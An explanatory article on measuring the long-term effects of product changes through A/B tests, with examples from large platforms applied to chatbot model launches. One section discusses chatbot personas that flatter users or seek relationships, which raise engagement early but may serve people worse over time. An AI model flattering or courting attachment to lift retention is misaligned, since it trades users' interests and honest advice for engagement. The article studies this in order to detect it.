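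People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a company that judged ads by time spent would have concluded that they made the product worse. It would have found no detectable harm if it had asked people what the product was worth to them, and nine years of data can't be used to determine which of these outcomes is the right one to judge by.

Over so many years, ads might have driven the people who hated them most off Facebook, and the survey would then have missed them. But the median respondent in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and the medians differed by only 11 days. Most respondents had therefore joined before the experiment began, so some members of the no-ads group may have seen ads before then, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they never have. Among people who saw the survey invitation, 3.1% of those without ads and 2.4% of those with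 ads completed the survey. The researchers used weights to correct for such differences. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth used to.

Long holdbacks can also accumulate differences that nobody intended to study. Collis and colleagues describe holdout groups on digital platforms as receiving none of the changes that a platform tests. If that was true of this group, the comparison would reflect those other changes as well as ads. The result also covers only the effect of removing ads for an individual user while Facebook still earns its money from them. A 0.5% holdback could not measure the effect of removing ads for everyone, because Facebook without any ads would be a different product.

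### Post-periods and carryover

A post-period begins when the A/B test ends. The company gives both arms the same version and keeps comparing them by their original assignment. This removes the immediate effect of the change, so any difference beyond chance must come from what people experienced during the test. Google found that this gave reliable and repeatable measurements for many kinds of change to search ads. It also compared the arms before each test, while they still had the same version, to check that the randomisation had worked.

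In the chatbot example, suppose both arms return to the current model after three months. If the habits people formed with the candidate persist, its former users will send 9.6 messages a day and control users 10.0, again a difference of −0.4. The two measurements agree only if the learned habits have the same effect with either model. Someone who has learned to write very short questions for the candidate might need more messages when the current model misinterprets those questions.

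An effect that outlasts its cause in this way is called carryover. Kohavi and colleagues saw it at Bing, where they gave both arms the same version for 7 days, ran the A/B test for 47 days, then switched the treatment off and tracked the same people for more than three weeks. The difference in sessions per user took until about the third week to fade. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had not fully recovered. Experimenters therefore have to measure early in the post-period, because a learned effect of −0.4 that fades steadily to zero over three weeks averages only −0.2 over those weeks.

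Sometimes little of a treatment's effect carries over after the experiment. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment with personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify. The large effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. The paper concludes that short exposure to the recommendations didn't change what people listened to in the long run. But Spotify briefly removed the podcast shelf from the app around that time, so people who had acquired a taste for podcasts may have had fewer chances to act on it.

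Carryover from one experiment can bias the next. Bing sorted its users into buckets and reused the same buckets across tests, so a new test could start with arms that already differed. The team noticed the problem when metrics unrelated to a change moved significantly, and many of these effects vanished in a rerun. It began re-randomising users for each test by changing the hash function, which spreads the effects of earlier tests evenly over the new arms. Before a test starts, the team can also apply the new split to the previous few days of data and pick another split if the future arms already differ on key metrics. The drawback of re-randomising is that experiments can no longer share a control group.

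A chatbot company that tests a new candidate every month has the same problem. If it always used the same tenth of its users as the treatment arm, those people would carry habits they formed with each rejected candidate into the next test. The company needs to keep each user's assignment fixed during a test and randomly reassign users before the next one.

### Re-randomising users every day

The post-period measures learning only after the treatment ends. Google's team solved this by running a second experiment alongside the first. One group of browser cookies gets the new version every day. A much larger pool gets the old version, but each day the system gives a fresh random sample of the pool the new version for that day only. On any date, the company can compare two groups using the new version, one that has used it for weeks and one that has almost no experience of it. The difference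 is the learned effect, or 10.2 − 10.6 in the example, and the company can track it as it develops. Because both groups see the same version on the same day, a seasonal change in the immediate effect cancels out.

Google's long-term studies usually applied a treatment for about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team's main paper, reports that people learned to notice or ignore ads depending on how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages behind them were. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to people's satisfaction after a click. On phones, the learned effects were so strong that Google cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years. The team estimated that people would respond well enough to the cut to raise revenue in the long run, whereas a short test could make showing more ads look more profitable.

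This is the clearest published case of a long-term design changing a major product decision, but Google is the only source for it. Gwern points out that the team doesn't say how much of the gain came from people searching more or staying longer, and how much from people clicking on more of the ads they saw. The team did address the suspicion that its results only reflected some peculiarity of cookies that survive for months. It found that larger changes produced larger effects, and argued that there was no reason for a flaw in the cookies to vary with the quality of the ads.

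Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, repeated the design with member accounts, which are more stable than cookies. For each level of advertising, they kept about 1 million members on that level for roughly three months. About 50 million others had a 0.42% chance of getting that level and otherwise saw the usual number of ads. As at Google, people who saw more ads gradually became less likely to click on them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the learned effects were still developing after three months. There was no measurable learned effect on total interactions with the feed.

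Sadeghi and colleagues describe a variant in which the company divides users at random into groups and permanently moves one more group to the new version each week. In any week it can compare the users who started first with those who have just started. The drawback is that each group is small. If n users are split equally into k groups, and σ² is the variance of the outcome between users, the variance of the estimated learned effect is 2kσ²/n. For difference-in-differences with two arms it is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a user's behaviour in the two periods. In a 12-week test with 13 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the staggered design's standard error is about two and a half times that of difference-in-differences. Sadeghi and colleagues confirmed the advantage of difference-in-differences in a simulation, but the effect they simulated didn't vary with the season,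 so the simulation couldn't show the bias that worried Google.

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, shows how to recover some of the lost precision. A test with staggered starts contains many versions of the same comparison. For example, people with three weeks of exposure can be compared with new starters in week 4 and again in week 5. The method averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulated tests, its confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's comparison. The simulations assigned people random starting dates. In a real test that enrols people when they first show up, late arrivals are probably lighter users, so comparing them with early arrivals would mix up learning with how often people use the product. The company can avoid this by assigning starting dates at random.

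### Applying the designs to chatbots

Fixed assignment should be easy to apply to chatbots, at least where people sign in. Holdbacks are harder to keep unbiased. Facebook could run one without people knowing that others saw ads, but AI companies announce their new models. Someone who reads about a new model and doesn't get it may feel unfairly treated or try a competitor, which would make the new model look better than it is.

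A post-period raises a different difficulty, because only the treatment arm loses a model it had grown used to, and some users would probably react to that loss, as the mourning for GPT-4o suggests. A company that decides to launch can avoid this by moving the control arm to the candidate instead. For the first few days after launch, both arms have the same model but only the treatment arm has long experience of it, so this period can serve as the post-period.

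After three months with a candidate, a person's chat history and saved memories also contain many of its replies, which the next model may read. The learned effect then combines a change in the person with a change in the data the model uses. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) addresses the general problem of measuring user learning when the product also adapts to each user. The distinction may not matter for a launch decision, since both kinds of change will accumulate after release. To separate them, a company could switch off stored memory for a random half of the long-exposed users and a random half of the new ones. If the learned effect were −0.4 messages with memory on and −0.3 with it off, stored data would account for roughly −0.1.

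Daily re-randomisation looks like the worst fit. Many people would notice if a chatbot's tone changed overnight in the middle of a long conversation and changed back the next day, whereas few notice an extra ad on a search page. The main concern is that the first-day response might be mostly surprise. Annoyance matters less, because at LinkedIn's rate, with one draw a day, each person would experience such a switch only about once every eight months. The design also works only for outcomes the company can record on the day, such as messages or ratings. It can't split 30-day retention into immediate and learned parts, because nobody in the daily sample uses the candidate for 30 days.

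Staggered starts avoid both problems. Each person changes model once, as they would in an ordinary release, and each group stays on the candidate long enough for the company to measure retention. The company can check whether people who started in week 1 are more or less likely to return during week 12 than people who started in week 8. This design would need more users than a two-arm test to detect the same difference. It would also have to keep the same candidate for all 12 weeks, so the company would have to delay its next models or give them to other users.

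## How the effect of a new model changes over time

A company planning a long-running test needs to know how a new model's effect is likely to change over time. In published experiments, effects have grown or shrunk by a factor of about three after the first weeks, but they have rarely changed sign. Most of the known reversals came from changes to the quality of what people see, and a new model's character may be a change of that kind.

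### Why effects drift

An effect can shrink over time because people respond strongly to something new and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. Kohavi and colleagues describe one at Microsoft, which changed the Hotmail link on its MSN home page so that it opened a new window. People probably clicked several times because they didn't expect this. The effect soon shrank but stayed positive, and Microsoft kept the change.

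A primacy effect is the opposite of a novelty effect: it makes a new version look worse at first than it will later. When a website rearranges its menus, experienced users are slower until they learn the new layout. Similarly, someone who has spent a year learning how to phrase requests for one chatbot model may get worse answers from a better model in the first week. Novelty and primacy effects are both forms of user learning, but people also learn things that have little to do with newness, such as how far to trust the answers.

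People who dislike a change may also take months to leave. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses Pandora's 21-month test of audio ads. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2.1%. About 40% of this decline came from people who no longer listened at all, 42% from people listening on fewer days, and 18% from people listening for less time on the days they listened.

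A metric that covers only active users does not capture the loss when users leave. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. The advertisements raised clicks per active user by 0.32 in the first week and by only 0.02 in the long run, but they also drove people away, and the expected number of clicks over each user's remaining time on the service fell by 0.70.

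An effect can also change with the time of year and with subscription renewal dates. Pandora's advertisers bought more ads in December than in January, so the difference in ads between the arms widened in December and narrowed afterwards. On subscription services, people who have decided to quit often wait until their renewal date. If a chatbot's subscriptions renew every 30 days and the dates are spread evenly, fewer than half of subscribers reach a renewal date during a 14-day test.

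Sigerson and colleagues give two other reasons the effect may vary over time. A change may only lead people to do sooner what they would have done anyway, or a recommender may run out of its best material.

### The shape of the curve

If an effect moves quickly at first and then levels off, an exponential curve is a reasonable description:

τ(t) = τ∞ + (τ₀ − τ∞) × 2^(−t/h)

Here τ₀ is the immediate effect, τ∞ is the effect after people have finished adjusting, and h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to move halfway from τ₀ to τ∞. Google's search-ads team found that a curve of this kind was a good fit for its experiments on the number of ads.

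Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of workshop participants, who estimated that the effect of ranking changes on a social platform's daily users has a half-life of about one month. Suppose a chatbot candidate's effect on daily users starts at zero and has the same half-life. The table shows how much of the eventual effect a test would find.

| Day of the test | Effect on that day | Average effect since the start |
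|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 8% |
| 14 | 28% | 15% |
| 30 | 50% | 28% |
| 90 | 88% | 58% |

The right-hand column matters because companies often average a metric over the whole test, as Meta does with breadth. If the candidate will eventually raise daily users by 1%, the average over a two-week test will show a gain of about 0.15%. A company could easily decide that this gain doesn't justify the candidate's running costs and reject it.

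The company could instead divide the effect on day 14 by 0.28 to predict the eventual effect. This works only if the company knows the half-life. If the true half-life were 60 days, only 15% of the effect would be visible by day 14, and the company would predict a gain of 0.54% instead of 1%. Dividing by 0.28 also makes the margin of error 3.6 times as large.

The half-life is difficult to estimate from the same short test. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day test in which the effect decayed at a rate of 0.33 per day, a half-life of about two days. Difference-in-differences gave an average estimate of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. The design with staggered starts gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, which is too imprecise to be useful. Nearly all of the change happened within those 14 days, but with a half-life of a month, most of it would happen after the test ended.

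A single curve may also hide differences in how quickly the effect settles across users and metrics. In LinkedIn's test of ad density, Yan and colleagues found that daily users quickly settled into a new pattern of clicking on ads, whereas people who had not visited for a month took much longer. Pandora ran a second experiment on more than seven million users for 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

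### How often the sign reverses

Most workshop participants did not consider sign reversals a common problem. They thought the public literature exaggerates them because a reversal makes a more interesting story. Microsoft's experience supports this view. In 2012 Kohavi and colleagues could not find an experiment in which novelty or primacy had turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. More often, a significant effect grew in its original direction. Netflix's comparison of two-week and two-month results also suggests that reversals are uncommon.

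This evidence has gaps. Microsoft's experiments typically last a few weeks or months, so they could not have revealed a reversal that takes a year. Companies also tend to stop tests that are going badly, which means few tests run long enough for an early loss to turn into a gain. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce and that the long tests that exist tend to cover a company's most significant changes.

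The best-known reversals come from Facebook and YouTube, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the signals it uses to demote low-quality posts. The most important signals were for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

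YouTube made a change in the opposite direction when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos. Three weeks later, people were spending 0.5% less time watching, but by three months they were watching more than a holdback group.

In the third case, Facebook began sending people only the notifications it judged relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control arm. They do not give the size of either effect.

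In all three cases, the immediate and learned effects probably had opposite signs. People click on clickbait, but a feed full of it gives them less reason to come back. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Their paper also draws on an earlier workshop, where many participants had found that predicted engagement was negatively correlated with measures of quality.

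With an exponential curve, an effect that changes sign crosses zero at

t = h × log₂[(τ∞ − τ₀) / τ∞]

Suppose a quality improvement lowers daily use by 0.5% at first and eventually raises it by 0.5%, with the gap between the current and eventual effect halving every 30 days. The effect crosses zero on day 30. If the eventual gain is only 0.1%, it crosses zero on day 78. A modest long-term improvement can therefore look like a loss for more than two months.

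If YouTube's 0.5% decline was statistically significant, a team following Microsoft's advice to stop early would have cancelled the change before its benefits appeared. Stopping early is still sensible for most changes, since most negative effects stay negative, but it is risky when a team has deliberately given up some engagement to improve quality.

The workshop participants named two other kinds of change whose early effects tend to reverse. Some games charge players so aggressively that revenue rises at first and then falls as players leave. Pricing tests can also mislead when customers book at different times before a trip, as Airbnb has found. Neither has an obvious counterpart in an ordinary model update, although the first might apply to a chatbot that introduces ads or tighter usage limits.

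### Changes in size

An effect can keep its sign and still change enough to alter a decision. At Pinterest, badges (small markers showing that something new is waiting) raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Launching the badges was still right if a 2.5% gain was worth the annoyance they caused, but anyone who planned around the 7% figure would have expected almost three times the actual benefit.

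Pandora's ad effects moved the other way. Its test had nine treatment groups, one for each combination of three, four or six interruptions per hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. The company phased in the differences over six weeks to avoid jarring listeners with a sudden increase. In practice, the group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest. By the end of the test, the group with the most ads had 2% fewer weekly listeners than the control group, and the group with the fewest had 1% more.

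These gaps grew slowly. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening hours by about 0.02% at the start of the test and 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three. The workshop participants cite the same experiment as one where the effect more than doubled between two months and one year. An exponential curve with a half-life of two and a half months would roughly fit both statements, because it reaches 24% of the final effect after one month, 43% after two and 96% after a year.

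When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this gain grew over a test of more than four months. Together, these cases suggest that a prompt to visit, such as a badge, becomes somewhat less effective when repeated, while a change to the experience can take months to affect how often people come back, though four or five experiments from large platforms can't establish this as a rule.

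Most workshop participants thought novelty effects were common, but they disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid them, but this doesn't address effects that develop over months.

### False trends

Many apparent trends are only noise. Teams usually follow a cumulative result, which averages all the data since the start of the test. Suppose both arms have the same model, and by chance the treatment arm does 0.6% worse than the control arm on day 1 and equally well on every later day. With the same number of users each day, the cumulative differences over the first four days are −0.6%, −0.3%, −0.2% and −0.15%. On a chart this looks like steady recovery, and a team might conclude that users are getting used to the candidate.

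Kohavi and colleagues describe a real A/A test, in which both arms get the same version. The cumulative effect on one of Microsoft's key metrics was negative on the first day and rose for the next three. A straight line through those points would have crossed zero on the fifth day and been positive by the sixth, but the effect settled around zero.

Early swings are large because few users have entered the test in the first days. In a test with a steady flow of new users and no real effect, the standard error after t days is proportional to 1/√t, so it is about 4.6 times as large after one day as after 21. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that the result on day 1 has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of results on day 21. The chance is 55% on day 2 and, by the same calculation, still 26% on day 7.

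False trends can look like novelty effects as well as primacy effects. If chance makes the first day unusually good, the cumulative estimate will probably decline afterwards, just as it would if people were losing interest. Plotting each day or week separately prevents earlier results from carrying over into later points, but it makes each point noisier.

Sorting users by how many days they have used the new version creates a different problem. Users who have already used it on five days are likely to be the most loyal, and the new version may affect them differently from everyone else. The effect would then seem to change with exposure even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

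### A test for real changes

Sadeghi and colleagues developed their difference-in-differences method partly to tell real changes from noise. The version that Microsoft uses for quick checks divides each user's time in the experiment, from when they first encounter it to when they leave, into two halves. The analyst applies the difference-in-differences formula to these halves instead of the first and last weeks. If the estimate's 95% confidence interval excludes zero, the effect has changed by more than chance would normally explain. Because each user has their own starting date, the test can include users who joined late.

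Microsoft used this test on an experiment with the MSN home page, where a button that used to open the Outlook.com website opened the Mail app instead. Clicks rose by 28% on that button, 27% on the one next to it and 4.7% on the whole page. The team believed that confused users kept clicking because they expected the old website, and that some tried the neighbouring button to see whether it had changed too. The extra clicks on the button fell rapidly over the following days. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying people further.

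Daily charts of total clicks on the page did not show clearly whether the effect was changing. The effect was significant on the first day, lost significance over the next few days and regained it on the last, and the first day's confidence interval overlapped almost all the others. The difference-in-differences test, which pools the data and compares people with their own earlier behaviour, showed a significant decline (p = 0.0083).

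A second example shows a limit of the test. After an update, a Microsoft application showed the treatment arm a special page about the changes, while the control arm saw the regular page with a small notice. Each arm had about 300,000 users. The treatment arm had 5.1% fewer views of the regular page than the control arm over the first three days and 3.1% fewer over the first week. By the third week the difference was 1.2% and no longer significant. The test detected a change in the first week but none in the second or third.

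The special page appeared only the first time people opened the updated application, and after that both arms saw the same thing. The missing page views would therefore have been concentrated at the start even if nobody had learned anything. Sadeghi and colleagues treat the change in the effect as user learning, but the test can show that the effect changed and can't show what caused the change.

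False alarms are also likely at Microsoft's scale. The company runs more than 1,000 experiments a month, each with tens or hundreds of metrics. Testing 20 metrics in each at the 5% threshold would produce about 1,000 false detections a month. A significant result is therefore more convincing when the team had a reason to expect a change before looking. When the result is significant, Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend running the experiment longer, until the effect stabilises.

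### Whether a chatbot's character works like clickbait

A candidate that flatters people more may please them at first but serve them worse over time, much like a feed with more clickbait. A candidate that flatters less could then show an early loss and a later gain, as YouTube did when it demoted tabloid-style videos. No chatbot company appears to have published an experiment that follows such a change for several months, but three shorter studies from 2025 and 2026 give some direct evidence.

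The most informative study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 2,028 adults in the UK. It compared five versions of the Llama 3.1 language model, made by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have personal experiences, while the coldest were formal and avoided any relationship. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

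In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, a 62% reduction. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so novelty wearing off and something like a primacy effect contributed about equally to the reduction. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout the month.

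Four weeks were not enough to show where the decline would end. If the gap kept shrinking by the same number of points each session, it would reach zero after about 11 more sessions and then reverse. If it instead shrank exponentially towards zero, with a half-life of about 13 sessions, it would never reverse.

People's attachment to the chatbots did not fade in the same way. At the end of each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose in all groups, and fastest with the relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a separation between liking something and wanting more of it. If return visits depend on wanting, a chatbot's character could raise retention lastingly even as people enjoy it less and less. The trial couldn't measure return visits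 directly because it scheduled the conversations.

A field experiment on a live chatbot platform comes closer to measuring how people behave when they choose when to visit. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) compares a relational persona with a control over 18 days. The persona increased the total time people spent in sessions by 9.3% in the first six days, 6.4% in the next six and 2.6% in the last six. Over the same period, its effects on the number of sessions and the variety of things people asked for grew. A company that tracked only time would have seen a fading novelty effect and missed the growing effect on visits. The extra visits could reflect attachment to the persona, but they could also reflect people finding more uses for the chatbot, as the increase in variety suggests.

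In the third study, *Tailored to you* (2026), people were at first less willing to take advice from two personalised chatbots than from an ordinary one. One of the personalised versions caught up over repeated sessions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.046), and the other showed no significant catch-up. People in every group came to find their chatbot more useful, at about the same rate. Without a control group, that improvement could have looked like an effect of personalisation.

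None of these results is a reversal, but Facebook's clickbait result was still favourable after a month. Clickbait is also an imperfect comparison, because people usually discover within seconds that a story is disappointing, and may blame the feed. Someone who acts on flattering advice may not find out for months that it was bad, or may never connect the outcome with the chatbot. Users' learning could then be too slow or too weak to turn an early gain in retention into a loss.

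The evidence so far suggests that a character's early appeal is more likely to fade than its effect on retention is to reverse. But a reversal is plausible enough that a company shouldn't apply a two-week stopping rule to a candidate designed to be more honest or less flattering. If daily use falls slightly while the company's measures of quality improve, a test of at least three months would give any later gain time to appear.

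## How much certainty longer tests and larger samples give

A three-month test gives a slow effect time to appear, but it may not measure that effect more precisely than a one-week test. For some outcomes, the confidence interval hardly narrows after the first few days, so a company that wants more precision has to add users.

### How many users a test needs

To plan a test, a company chooses the smallest effect it wants to detect and the test's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of that size. A power of 80% is the common target, according to *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026), which also shows how to estimate power by simulating users when an outcome is too complicated for a formula.

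For a simple comparison of two averages, a formula is enough. Let n be the number of users in each arm, σ² the variance of the outcome between users and δ the true effect. The difference between the arms then has a standard error of

SE = √(2σ²/n)

At the 5% level, a gain is significant if the estimate exceeds 1.96 SE. Estimates scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84 SE. For 80% power, these two points have to coincide, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE = 2.8 SE. Squaring both sides gives δ² = 7.84 × 2σ²/n, and therefore

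n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

For a yes-or-no outcome with share p, the variance is p(1 − p). If 30-day retention is 40%, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Detecting a rise from 40.0% to 40.4% takes 16 × 0.24 / 0.004² = 240,000 users per arm.

The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. Larsen and colleagues apply it to an online shop whose visitors spend $1.25 on average, with a standard deviation of $6. The shop needs 147,456 visitors per arm to detect a 5% change in revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might care about a change of 0.02%, which is $10 million a year. With the same spending pattern, it would need 9.2 billion visitors per arm, more than the world's population.

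The effects of new models vary almost as widely. For each of two published gains, the table shows how many users a company would need to detect a gain of the same relative size in a 40% retention rate.

| Relative gain | Change in retention | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8%, Meta's largest gain in breadth | 3.5 points | 3,100 |
| 1%, the running example | 0.4 points | 240,000 |
| 0.0359%, the gain in *SERM* | 0.014 points | 186 million |

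The last gain, in 14-day retention, comes from *SERM*, in which ByteDance tested a search model on about 70 million users per arm. The team multiplies the gain by the size of an arm to get 25,130 extra user-days, or roughly one for every 2,800 users.

Even with 70 million users per arm, this estimate is imprecise. The p-value of 0.0278 implies a standard error of about 0.016%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.004% to 0.068%. The team considers a 0.01% gain in retention important on its platform, but a test of this size would detect a true gain that small only about 9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 1.5 billion users per arm.

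### Why more weeks may not help

Most people expect a longer test to be more precise because it collects more data. Kohavi and colleagues found that this wasn't true of sessions per user, the metric they recommend for Bing. They looked at the interval for the percentage change, whose width is roughly proportional to

CV / √n

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. As a test runs, more people use the product, so √n grows, where n is the number of users. At Bing, the CV of sessions per user also rose, because the standard deviation grew faster than the mean. As a result, CV/√n changed by less than 10% over 31 days.

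Suppose a test has 100,000 users per arm after a week and 200,000 after a month, while the coefficient of variation (CV) rises from 1.5 to 2.1. The CV divided by the square root of the number of users per arm is 0.0047 on both dates, so three more weeks and twice as many users have not improved precision. The CV probably rises because frequent users keep adding sessions while late arrivals contribute only one or two. Deleted cookies also add variation, because one person can then appear as several users.

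Following a fixed group for longer has a similar problem, because someone who uses a chatbot heavily this week will probably do so next week. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, a paper from Meta, measure how much information t days of data contain:

n_eff(t) = t² / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the results of days i and j, and the sum covers every pair of days up to t, including each day with itself. If the days were independent, t days would count as t. If any two days had a correlation of 0.5, 7 days would count as 1.75 independent days and 28 days as 1.93. The interval after four weeks would be only 5% narrower than after one week, whereas four times as many users would halve it. Real correlations probably weaken as days get further apart, so a long test would narrow the interval somewhat more.

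Kohavi and colleagues found that confidence intervals do shrink as a test runs longer for many other metrics, especially bounded ones such as the clickthrough rate. For 30-day retention, each person contributes a single yes or no, so enrolling people for four weeks instead of one improves precision as long as new people keep arriving. After enrolment closes, waiting longer lets the company measure 60-day or 90-day retention, with the same number of people or fewer, but doesn't make the 30-day figure more precise.

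Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend more users per day for metrics like sessions per user. They run tests for at least a week to cover every day of the week, and run them longer mainly in case the effect is delayed. Sigerson and colleagues point out that adding users isn't always possible, because experiments compete for traffic. A company that puts half its users in one three-month test has fewer left for testing the next models.

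### Rare harms

Extra weeks are most useful for harms that keep producing new cases. For a rare outcome, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p. If a candidate changes the risk by a fraction r, the effect is δ = rp and the formula becomes

n ≈ 16 / (r²p)

Detecting a 10% increase in a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 requires 16 / (0.01 × 0.001) = 1.6 million users per arm. That is almost seven times as many as in the retention example, even though the relative change is ten times as large.

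The control arm needs n × p = 16/r² cases, however rare the harm is. Detecting a 10% increase takes 1,600 cases, whether they come from many users in a short time or fewer users over a longer time. If 1 user in 1,000 is newly affected each month, a control arm of 400,000 users has 400 cases after one month and about 1,600 after four, so the smallest increase the company can reliably detect falls from about 20% to about 10%.

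This calculation assumes that new people are affected at a steady rate. If all the cases occur in the first week of use, or if the same people are counted again each month, the extra months add little certainty. By the time a 10% increase is detectable, the candidate will also have harmed about 160 more people than the current model. Large increases can be detected much sooner. A doubling would be detectable with about 24 cases in one arm and 48 in the other, which arms of this size would reach in two days.

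A test may produce no cases of the rarest harms. If none of n users is affected, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. With no cases among 400,000 users, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 133,000, which would mean about 750 people harmed in a product with 100 million users.

### Looking before the end

The 5% false-positive rate holds only if the company analyses the data once, on a date fixed in advance. But dashboards update daily, and people are tempted to stop the test as soon as the result becomes significant, a practice known as peeking. Each look adds another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced looks at independent batches of users, a candidate with no effect has about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. If the company kept looking indefinitely, it would eventually get a significant result even though the candidate had no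 effect.

A confidence sequence solves this by replacing the single interval with a series of wider ones. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect on one chosen date, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it on every date. The company can therefore look at the results whenever it likes and stop the test for any reason. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought this approach to A/B testing, and the testing company Optimizely adopted it. Adobe later built a version into its platform. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues checked that version on thousands of real experiments.

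One way to build such a sequence starts from the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Larsen and colleagues describe. At each look, the company calculates how much better the data fit a range of possible effects than no effect. Call this ratio Λ. If the estimate τ̂ is approximately normal with standard error s, and the company expects effects of typical size φ, then

Λ = √[s² / (s² + φ²)] × exp[φ²τ̂² / (2s²(s² + φ²))]

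The company declares an effect if Λ ever reaches 20. When there is no effect, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. However long the gambler plays, the chance of ever holding $20 is at most 1 in 20, and this is why the false-positive rate stays below 5%. The always-valid p-value is the smallest value of 1/Λ so far, capped at 1. Applying the same test to every possible effect, and keeping those it hasn't ruled out, gives the interval

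τ̂ ± s × √{(1 + s²/φ²) × [ln(1 + φ²/s²) + 5.99]}

In the running example with 400,000 users per arm, the estimate is 0.4 points and the standard error is 0.11. If the company sets φ to 0.3 points before the test, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.73 points. That is about 55% wider than the interval from a single planned analysis, which runs from 0.19 to 0.61, and narrowing it to that width would take about 2.4 times as many users. This is close to the best case, because φ suits the size of this test. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) shows that such intervals can shrink almost as fast as ordinary ones, in proportion to 1/√t apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

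The guarantee also depends on calculating the standard error correctly. Larsen and colleagues warn that the original method assumes independent observations, which may not hold when the same person keeps coming back. Retention is safer than daily messages in this respect because it counts each person once.

A company with a fixed deadline can look at results early and lose less statistical power by using a group sequential design. These designs, which come from clinical trials, allow a limited number of looks and don't reserve any of the permitted error for dates after the deadline. In Perini and colleagues' version, Meta calculates each day the probability that the final result will pass the launch threshold. It launches the change if this probability is high enough, abandons it if it is low enough, and otherwise continues the test. Across about 2,000 real experiments and A/A tests, the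 average duration fell from 14 days to 8, although a test that reached neither limit ran for 17 days. Meta accepted a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

The saving depends on following the rule. If a team ignores a signal to abandon a change and keeps testing, the change gets more chances to pass by luck. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also finds a trade-off in tuning one sequential test, where the setting that gives the most power isn't the one that lets the test stop soonest.

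None of these methods protects a company from stopping before a slow effect appears, because a valid interval on day 8 describes only the effect up to day 8. For a test of long-term effects, it makes more sense to allow early stopping for serious harm but wait for the planned date before declaring a benefit.

### Many metrics and many dates

A team that tracks 20 unrelated metrics has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive in a single check. If it checks every week for 12 weeks, it makes 240 comparisons. A typical platform has hundreds of metrics, so a team can nearly always find one that supports the launch.

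The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 metrics, each p-value has to fall below 0.0025, and keeping 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many users, which raises the retention example from 240,000 to 460,000 per arm. Dividing by all 240 comparisons would be too strict, because one week's results closely resemble the next week's. A confidence sequence already covers all the dates, so the company only has to correct it for the 20 metrics. At best, the resulting intervals are about twice as wide as ordinary ones.

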